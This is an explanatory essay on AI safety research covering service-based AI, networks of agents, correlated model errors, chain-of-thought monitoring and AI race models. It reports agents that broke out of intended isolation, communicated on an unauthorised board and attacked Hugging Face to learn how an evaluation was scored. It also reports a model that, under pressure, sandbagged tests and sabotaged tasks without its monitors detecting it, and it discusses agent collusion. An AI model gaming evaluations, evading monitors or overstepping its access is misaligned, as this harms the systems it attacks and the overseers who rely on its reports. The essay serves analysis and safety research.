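*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general intelligence as a growing set of services. Each does a limited task, such as translating a document, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. Some services develop new ones. If a customer needs a service that doesn't exist yet, these services interpret the request, build a system, test it and improve it after release. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, and says "comprehensive" has in effect the same meaning as "general" in AGI.

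People who worried about superintelligence usually imagined a single agent that pursued its own goals and rewrote itself to become more capable. Drexler argues that fast progress doesn't require such an agent. AI research consists of tasks that people do, such as designing and testing networks. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too. Each improvement then speeds up the next, but the systems that customers use don't have to modify themselves.

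He thinks this would be safer, partly because a service stops when its task is done. A translation system, for example, takes in text, produces a translation and stops. It may need deep knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but training it for both quality and efficiency discourages the use of computing power for anything else. Developers can test a fixed version before release, control what information it receives and erase its memory between tasks. They can also have one system propose a plan and others look for faults in it.

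Drexler rejects the common assumption that a group of very capable systems would behave like one large agent. Competing services can have opposed goals, and a customer can ask one to criticise another. This shows that a group needn't act as one agent, though it still could. If all the members have the same goal and can communicate freely, there may be little difference between the group and a single agent.

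### How services become agents

One objection is that general systems may work better than collections of narrow ones. In 2019 Drexler saw no reason to expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on very different tasks. Since then, single language models have learned to translate, write programs and answer medical questions. His description of AI products has held up better, because companies still sell much of this ability as limited services, such as tools that summarise meetings. But these limits now often come from how a company uses the model rather than from what the model can do, so they are easier to remove.

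A single agent may also be faster. If an army passes every decision through a forecaster, a planner and a critic, it may lose to a rival whose agent has all the information and acts immediately. Drexler replies that armies and companies want good services, which don't require agents with open-ended goals. But he admits that people may build programs to make as much money as possible, and that these would be particularly hard to deal with.

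The other main objection is that people can assemble services into an agent. Suppose a programmer takes one service that makes plans, one that predicts their results and one that carries out commands. She adds a short program that stores a goal and calls the three in turn until the goal is reached. Each service finishes its task in seconds, but the assembly may pursue the goal for months. Developers build many of today's AI agents in roughly this way, using a language model for most of the steps.

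Drexler largely accepts this objection. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He expects people to build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. He hopes that very capable security and oversight services will exist first. This looks less likely now that the same models provide the services and run the agents.

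### Patchwork AGI

In Drexler's account, people develop services on purpose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with general capability that nobody planned.

The argument for Patchwork AGI begins with the uneven skills of individual agents. Developers give agents different tools, and software that makes an agent better at one job can make it worse at others, so agents specialise. Customers have a reason to keep using specialists, because a leading model costs too much for most tasks. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents discover one another's skills and pass work along. In time the network may be able to do everything that people routinely do, even though no single agent in it can.

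In one example, a coordinating agent has to produce a financial report. It directs a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results.

Testing agents one at a time could miss this kind of ability. Suppose a task has three steps and each of three agents specialises in a different one, succeeding at that step 90% of the time but at each of the others only 10% of the time. An agent tested alone would have a 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%, chance of finishing the task. If each agent does the step it specialises in, the group's chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Even if each of the two handovers fails 10% of the time, the group succeeds 59% of the time.

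A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a network of agents may form without any release to test before. The network's abilities could grow slowly as agents gain skills, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues think it might not need a central coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another. People could also do narrow jobs for the network without setting its goals. To detect general capability that emerges this way, called Patchwork AGI, overseers would have to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and look for stable clusters of agents that interact closely.

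How soon general capability could come from many systems working together depends partly on the cost of putting agents to work. The network of agents will stay sparse if that cost remains high, but it could grow faster than the safeguards if common standards bring the cost close to zero.

The argument's weakest assumption is that individual agents will stay narrow. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models couldn't manage software tasks longer than about three hours. In May 2026, METR reported a figure of at least 16 hours for one model, based on tasks it completes half the time. If single models keep improving like this, one may become general before any group of narrow agents does. The problem with testing would remain, though, because a group of highly capable agents might also be able to do more than any one of them.

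### Can a group outdo the best single model?

*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that systems of agents can learn exponentially more efficiently than a single model. If that is right, general AI could come from moderately sized models that many more organisations can afford.

Their first argument is that a single model has to compromise, because it uses one set of parameters for every task and each task may have a different ideal set. If a model has one parameter and two equally important tasks, with ideal values of 0 and 10, the best compromise is 5, which is wrong for both. Two specialist models could each use the ideal value for their own task.

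Their second argument concerns data. They compare

single model: error ≈ N^(−1/D)

specialists: error ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

Here N is the number of training examples and K is the number of specialists. D is the number of dimensions (independent ways the inputs can vary) for all the tasks together, and d is the number for the most complex single task. If D is 20 and d is 4, the single model needs about a million times as much data (2²⁰) to halve its error, while the specialists need 16 times as much (2⁴).

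Both arguments depend on assumptions that don't fit recent general models well. The first argument assumes that each task has its own isolated best setting. A network with billions of parameters usually has many good settings for a task, and some may suit several tasks, because the network can process a poem differently from an equation. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't have the simple mathematical form they assume, but argue that the conclusion holds as long as the tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. How much the tasks conflict, however, is the point in dispute.

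In the second argument, Liao and colleagues assume that something sends nearly every input to the right specialist, but they give the single model no such information and assume it has to learn the whole 20-dimensional space. Yet they also assume that real inputs occupy only small, simpler regions of that space. A single network that learned to recognise those regions wouldn't need to learn the empty space between them.

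They also assume at first that different tasks have almost nothing in common. In an appendix they allow for a shared fraction γ. Ignoring constants, the specialists then need this many times as much data as the single model:

K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

where ε is the error they are aiming for. With ten specialists, a target error of 0.1 and the same D and d as before, the result depends heavily on the overlap.

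| Overlap between tasks | Data the specialists need, relative to the single model |
|---|---|
| None | One trillionth |
| 75% | The same |
| 90% | About 250 times as much |

Liao and colleagues say the specialists keep an exponential advantage at any overlap below 100%. This holds as the target error approaches zero, but it may not hold at errors anyone would aim for in practice.

Real tasks can overlap a great deal. Drexler describes a Google network that translated between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more parameters than a network for a single pair, yet its performance came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair networks.

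The line between a single model and a group is also unclear. Liao and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a simple case of their theory, so a developer can get some of the benefit of specialists within what most people would call one model. They extend the theory to agents that pass work to one another, but they give no separate proof of the main theorem and report no experiments. They acknowledge that groups of agents often fail in practice and blame this on poor design.

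The paper therefore gives good reasons to expect specialists to do better when tasks are separate, but it doesn't show that a single model can't become general. Patchwork AGI requires only that groups of systems can do important tasks that their members can't do alone, whether or not a single model can become general.

### How groups fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same result but their actions don't fit together, as when two hospital agents each leave an urgent order for the other to handle. In conflict, the agents' goals differ, as when two hospitals' agents hoard a scarce drug. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as rival shops' pricing programs keeping prices high. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing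 algorithms learned to collude by observing the market, without communicating.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. More communication would help the hospital agents avoid missing an order, but it could also help pricing programs collude.

Drexler thinks people can easily prevent collusion among systems that answer questions. Collusion is most likely when there are few systems, they are similar, they can observe one another's repeated decisions, and the plan works even if some refuse to take part. It is much harder under the opposite conditions.

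Suppose ten critics check a dangerous plan and any one of them can block it. If each independently has a 90% chance of wrongly approving the plan, the chance that all ten approve it is 35%. With 100 critics, it is about 1 in 38,000. But if the critics all share one flaw, the chance that they all approve the plan could stay at 90% however many there are.

### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the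 attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

Having many agents gave no protection here, because the attack didn't need all of them and went ahead without the roughly 500 that didn't join. The agents could communicate, and they all came from the same developer. The incident shows that a developer can intend to isolate its agents and fail. It doesn't refute Drexler, whose argument was about question-answering systems that people had deliberately made different and kept apart. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed what hundreds would do together.

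We can't infer much from the incident about whether agents from rival companies, with different training, would cooperate in the same way. It isn't evidence of Patchwork AGI either, because 700 similar agents might mostly have done the same kind of work in parallel, without the group having abilities its members lacked. One case also isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks are likely to happen.

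### Safeguards for the whole group

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a market in which agents trade services.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design of the market | Controlled access to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, automatic pauses |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop the agent |
| Monitoring | Trained human overseers, searches for unusually capable clusters |
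| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Some of these ideas come from finance. If transactions between agents suddenly surged, a "circuit breaker" would slow or pause the market, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Overseers would keep the exact triggers secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them. An agent might also have to put down a deposit before taking on a risky task, and would lose it if it behaved maliciously or negligently.

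Deposits work only if overseers are good at detecting cheating. If an agent's owner would gain $1 million from undetected cheating and overseers catch 10% of cases, the expected gain from cheating is $900,000, so the deposit has to exceed $9 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they catch half, any deposit over $1 million is enough.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible dealings between agents instead of trying to interpret what happens inside one network. This is an advantage only while the agents use channels that someone is watching. The agents in the July incident used an unauthorised message board.

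The layers also have to fail independently. If they do, and each misses 10% of dangerous behaviour, only 0.01% gets past all four. But if they all rely on the same flawed AI model to judge what is dangerous, the full 10% could get through. This could easily happen, because the proposal uses AI to judge whether agents have met their contracts, to help monitor them and to attack the market in tests.

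Safeguards can also make agents less useful, because every connection that lets agents affect the real world is also a possible way for harm to get out. People may be unable to check decisions as fast as agents make them. Developers who pay for thorough checks may lose customers to those who don't, unless buyers will pay more for certified agents. Whoever runs the system for identifying and pausing agents would also have great power, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that a powerful group of people, or the patchwork itself, could take control of it. They acknowledge that many of the safeguards don't yet exist in practice.

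### When division lowers the risk

Dividing general capability among many systems lowers the risk if each system has limited access to the world, if the systems that check the others fail independently of them, and if someone can stop the whole group. These conditions are hard to meet, and adding more agents doesn't satisfy any of them. A thousand copies of one model with the same permissions may be more dangerous than a single copy, because they can do more at once.

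If people make each system safe but pay little attention to how the systems interact, dividing capability among them moves the risk to their interactions. That makes it harder to say who is responsible. If agents from four companies together cause a blackout, each company may be able to show that its own agent did what it was told. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole for what its employees do together. This may be harder to apply to a loose network of agents, which, unlike a firm, may have no address or bank account.

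When general capability is spread across many systems, people who test one system at a time underestimate the danger. A government that planned to act only once a single model passed a test of general ability could act too late, because a group of models working together might already have that ability.

Over the next five years, spreading general capability across many systems seems more likely to move or hide the risk than to lower it much. Companies can already connect agents, but most safeguards for groups of agents are still proposals. Over several decades, this arrangement could become safer if people build those safeguards and keep the systems different enough to check one another.

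## Does reliance on similar models make failures spread, or make safety work easier?

Reliance on similar models can both spread failures and make safety work easier. If developers share a method, their systems may share its flaws, and a customer who switches from one company's system to another's may not escape them. But a test or safeguard that works on one system may well work on the others, so safety researchers don't have to start again for each developer.

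Shared flaws matter most when people use one AI system to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, 1% of failures get past both. More generally,

both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same failures. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.5, 55 of every 1,000 failures get past both checkers, while a company that assumed independence would expect 10. The second checker catches less than half of what the first one missed, whereas an independent one would catch nine-tenths.

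### When employers share an algorithm

Employers already use software to score job applications, and many may use the same product, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate for each employer than the alternative and nothing unexpected goes wrong.

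For example, imagine that two firms each want to hire one person. One applicant is outstanding and the others are all equally good. Each firm's own recruiter has a 50% chance of recognising the outstanding applicant, independently of the other. An algorithm that both firms could buy has a 70% chance. If both firms make her an offer, she is equally likely to accept either. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

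| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But the chance that either hires her is 70% if both use it and 75% if both rely on recruiters, because one recruiter may spot her when the other doesn't. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because every driver has a reason to use it. A good enough algorithm avoids the problem, since one with an 80% chance of recognising her would do better than the two recruiters together.

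The loss may also be fairly small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that one kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves other kinds of market to future work.

A small total loss can still fall heavily on a few people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied cases in which every decision-maker rejects the same person. If one of ten employers wrongly rejects an applicant, she has nine more chances when the employers make mistakes independently, but may have none when they all use the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a base model, will reject the same people more often. In their tests, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but the results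 for sharing a base model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Employers who buy from different companies might expect to avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different language models make different mistakes, using three datasets. The largest, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Another, from Stanford's HELM project, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs.

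Two good models will agree on most right answers, so Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the HELM questions, which have three wrong options each, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

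Models from the same company agreed more often on both sets of questions. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different developers and designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

They also simulated a job market. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, though.

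Monoculture had some benefits for applicants when Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. When all the firms used one model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same few people received many offers and could choose. Sending more applications also gave less of an advantage. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

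In the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from five companies, even though these made more similar mistakes than a random selection did. Accuracy can therefore make up for a lack of variety. For example, if two checkers each miss 5% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same 2.6% or so of failures. If two less accurate checkers each miss 10% and the correlation is 0.2, they both miss the same 2.8%.

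Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what similar mistakes do to AI systems that grade or train other AI systems. They built on a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two checkers that each miss 10% of failures, with a correlation of 0.5, are both right on 85.5% of failures and both wrong on 5.5%, so they agree on 91%. Independent checkers with the same accuracy would agree on 82%. The similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, which is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

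In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had been more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A company can't avoid this bias simply by choosing a judge from another developer.

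In another experiment, a larger model learned from a smaller one's answers. It improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, probably because the smaller model's answers there contained information that the larger model lacked.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people need them more, because people have more trouble finding mistakes by highly capable models. Goel and colleagues suggest that switching to a different design, such as the state space model Mamba, may not be enough to increase variety. If so, shared training data may matter more than shared design.

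### The dispute over the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such findings depend heavily on how much agreement researchers expect as a baseline. The two 2025 studies corrected for each model's accuracy, but their baselines didn't allow for some questions being harder than others. The three are partly criticizing their own work, because Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Raghavan co-wrote the original work on hiring.

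Difficulty alone can make independent checkers look correlated. Suppose a fifth of all failures are hard to detect, and each of two checkers misses half of these and none of the others. Each then misses 10% of failures overall. If their misses on the hard cases are independent, both miss a quarter of those cases, or 5% of all failures. The correlation between their misses is then 0.44 across all failures, even though it is zero within the hard cases.

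Jo and colleagues re-examined the HELM and Hugging Face data using item response theory, a method from psychological testing. In its basic form,

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier questions, a measures how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. When Jo and colleagues let d vary between questions, the excess correlation shrank substantially. For some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

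However, researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong because of the same training flaw, the question counts as hard and the flaw doesn't show up in the results. To demonstrate this, Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They found little correlation when they analysed these models alone, but the forests' similarity became visible when they added other kinds of model. The same happened with OpenAI's language models in the HELM data. Jo and colleagues also proved that a complicated enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

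Jo and colleagues couldn't determine whether the HELM models were independent or so alike that their similarity didn't show in the data. In the Hugging Face data, which were clearer, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models. They recommend that researchers include a wide variety of models, justify their baseline and check whether the result holds under other baselines.

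Whether mistakes become more similar as models improve is still an open question. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend. Jo and colleagues mainly tested how correlated mistakes were, not whether the correlation increased with accuracy. All three studies also rely mostly on tests with a fixed set of answers, and the two from 2025 cover models that are now old. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the mistakes that today's agents make on tasks lasting several hours.

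In the example with hard cases, someone who relies on two checkers will miss 5% of failures, whether or not this overlap is called monoculture. But the cause of the overlap matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing one checker won't help much if some failures are hard for any observer to detect, but a person or a different kind of program may catch failures that are hard only for language models. The most useful test is therefore to add a checker that works differently and count how many of the shared misses it catches.

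### Safety techniques that work on many systems

Developers who share a method can also share safeguards. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, a person or another program reads a reasoning model's intermediate steps for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended more research on the technique, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They could recommend the same safeguard to all these companies because the companies' models reason in similar ways.

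Outside investigators can also use models' chains of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, 2026) that reading them was one of the only ways to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in the July attack on Hugging Face.

A flaw in a shared method can reach every system that uses it without anyone deliberately spreading it, but a safeguard protects only the systems whose developers install it. If all developers rely on the same safeguard, they may also all lose it at about the same time.

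Chain-of-thought monitoring already seems to be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected by the company's monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed report, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

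These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and that it drew about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could come from weaker monitoring.

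### Did a new design weaken the monitoring?

Some safety experts blamed a change in the transformer. Kahn reports that part of Astra uses a looped design, which runs its calculations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. This can save a lot of computing power, but the extra reasoning takes place in numbers that people can't read. Several experts worried less about Astra than about competitors, who might copy the technique and take it further.

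Raschka, who writes about how language models work, replied that looping doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden calculation before each word, as making an ordinary model larger also does. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that this hidden calculation can't build up indefinitely over a whole task, but still calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning.

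Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, agrees that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less, but his reasons would apply even without the new design. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve harder problems without writing anything down. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki has an interest in defending its design, but Raschka's comparison with larger models supports his last reason. A safety technique can evidently lose some of its value even if developers keep the same basic method.

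A bigger design change can also do less damage than expected. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind model that starts with a block of random words and repeatedly revises the whole block, instead of writing word by word. They measured its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculations between points where people can read what the model is doing. If the model's intermediate states were unreadable, its depth would be up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, a similar model that writes one word at a time.

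The researchers then replaced the hidden part of these states with a few of the most likely words at each position. The model performed just as well, which suggests that it depended on little unreadable information. If the intermediate states count as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The two models were also similarly easy to monitor. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models. DiffusionGemma was a favourable case, because its developers adapted it from Gemma 4 and its design keeps the hidden numbers close to those that represent words.

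Developers could use opaque serial depth as an early warning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) shows how to calculate an upper limit on this depth for a proposed design. However, a developer could exploit a loophole in the measure by converting hidden numbers into words that only look like reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a stricter definition to close this loophole, but recommends using it alongside direct tests of monitoring.

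### If the method changes

A completely different method could make some safety research irrelevant. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers often study a safety problem within one kind of AI. For example, research on whether people can safely interrupt a system is mainly about reinforcement learning. A program that learns to maximise its reward may learn to avoid being switched off, because it gets no reward while it is off, but a program that only labels photographs has no such incentive.

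Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish the kinds of AI system people build (artefacts, such as robots) from the methods used to build them (techniques, such as neural networks). They used documents from AI Topics, an AAAI collection, to map safety research onto both. They found that this research concentrated on a few paradigms and didn't do enough to anticipate new ones, and recommended that researchers specify which artefacts and techniques a safety problem applies to.

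The same distinction helps identify which of today's safeguards would still work after a change of method. The table is a rough judgement, because nobody has tried most of these safeguards on very different systems.

| Safeguard | What it needs | After a change of method |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning in readable text | Lost if systems reason only in numbers |
| Activation monitoring | Access to the numbers inside a neural network | Adaptable to other neural networks |
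| Training on human ratings | A system that learns from rewards | Adaptable to many learning systems |
| AI judges | Capable models that make different mistakes | Possibly better, if the new systems fail differently |
| Tests of behaviour | Realistic tasks | Usable, though testers may need new tasks |
| Limits on access | Secure computers | Usable with any system |

Activation monitoring means checking a neural network's internal activity for patterns that accompany behavior such as deception. Pachocki hopes to combine it with chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI would then depend less on readable text, but just as much on neural networks. A new method of building AI could also make safety work easier. Program synthesis might, for example, if its programs stayed short enough to read.

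*Conceptual issues in AI safety* argues that funders of safety research should consider how long the current paradigm is likely to last. Suppose one technique would halve a risk but works only on language models, and another would cut the risk by 30% for any system. The specialised technique is better if the chance that the dangerous system will be a language model is above 60%. That seems likely over the next five years, but much less certain over several decades.

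Work on current systems can also lead to safety techniques that nobody could have planned. Pachocki notes that progress on reasoning models, which barely existed when Hernández-Orallo and colleagues made their map, made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. A new method might bring new safeguards in the same way, but researchers would need time to find them. If a method went from its first impressive results to superintelligence within two years, as Steven Byrnes expects of brain-like AI, researchers might have to rely mainly on limiting access and testing behaviour.

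## Is the world safer with one project or with many?

A single AI project would have no rivals to beat, so it would have less reason to cut corners. But everyone would depend on the competence and good intentions of the people who ran it. Several projects can check one another, though each may take risks to get ahead. The number of developers probably matters less than whether they can make and enforce agreements.

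### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could work without precautions. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Once a team has won, only its own safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

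A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each rival team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead by choosing

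leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4.

Now suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that enmity is 1. The average gap between the highest and second-highest of n such numbers is 1/(n + 1), so

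expected chance of disaster = 1 − 1/(n + 1)

This is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. It matches the paper's general formula for this case, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), where µ, the highest possible capability, is at most e. Adding teams increases the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together.

These figures depend on the extreme values chosen for µ and e, so they aren't estimates of the risk from AI. When µ is higher, differences in capability matter more, so teams gain less by skimping on safety.

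The race also leaves the teams worse off. With two teams and full enmity, each has a 1/2 chance of winning and the winner has a 1/3 chance of success, so each team's expected payoff is 1/6. If both could commit to complete safety, each could expect 1/2. Both would therefore gain from an enforceable agreement made before they knew who was ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by companies to share extraordinarily large profits. Such a promise could reduce enmity because losing would be less bad.

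### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The table shows the results of their formulas for a few cases.

| Teams | Highest capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
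| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the safest case is the one where teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that can't tell whether it is close behind gains little, on average, by cutting corners.

When µ is high, teams are usually safer knowing only their own capability than knowing everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so a reckless team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. If teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, even if both are very capable. When µ and enmity are both low, sharing the information can be safer, as in the third row.

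The last two rows show an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

Secrecy has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can interfere with building the trust that would reduce enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy would also make public debate about the risks harder.

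### How realistic is the race?

The most capable team doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. In their version two states compete, and the chance that the one in front wins is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.1, the state in front has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 50. The original model is the case in which m is infinite and any lead guarantees victory.

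More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, this knowledge makes the race safer if decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, American analysts believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

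Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works. Scaling is closer to the first case, since more data and computing power bring fairly predictable gains. A race in which laboratories share a predictable method may therefore be more dangerous than a race that any of them could win with a lucky discovery.

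In their model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. This makes the race even more dangerous, because each state alone bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

Second place may also be worth more than either model suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, countries would have less reason to gamble. But leaders' beliefs about what winning would bring also matter. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which strong safety efforts often failed because countries that were behind started a war to prevent a rival's permanent dominance. A large lead makes the leading team more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in these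 games it could provoke an attack. The games show how players imagine governments would behave, which is weak evidence of what governments would do.

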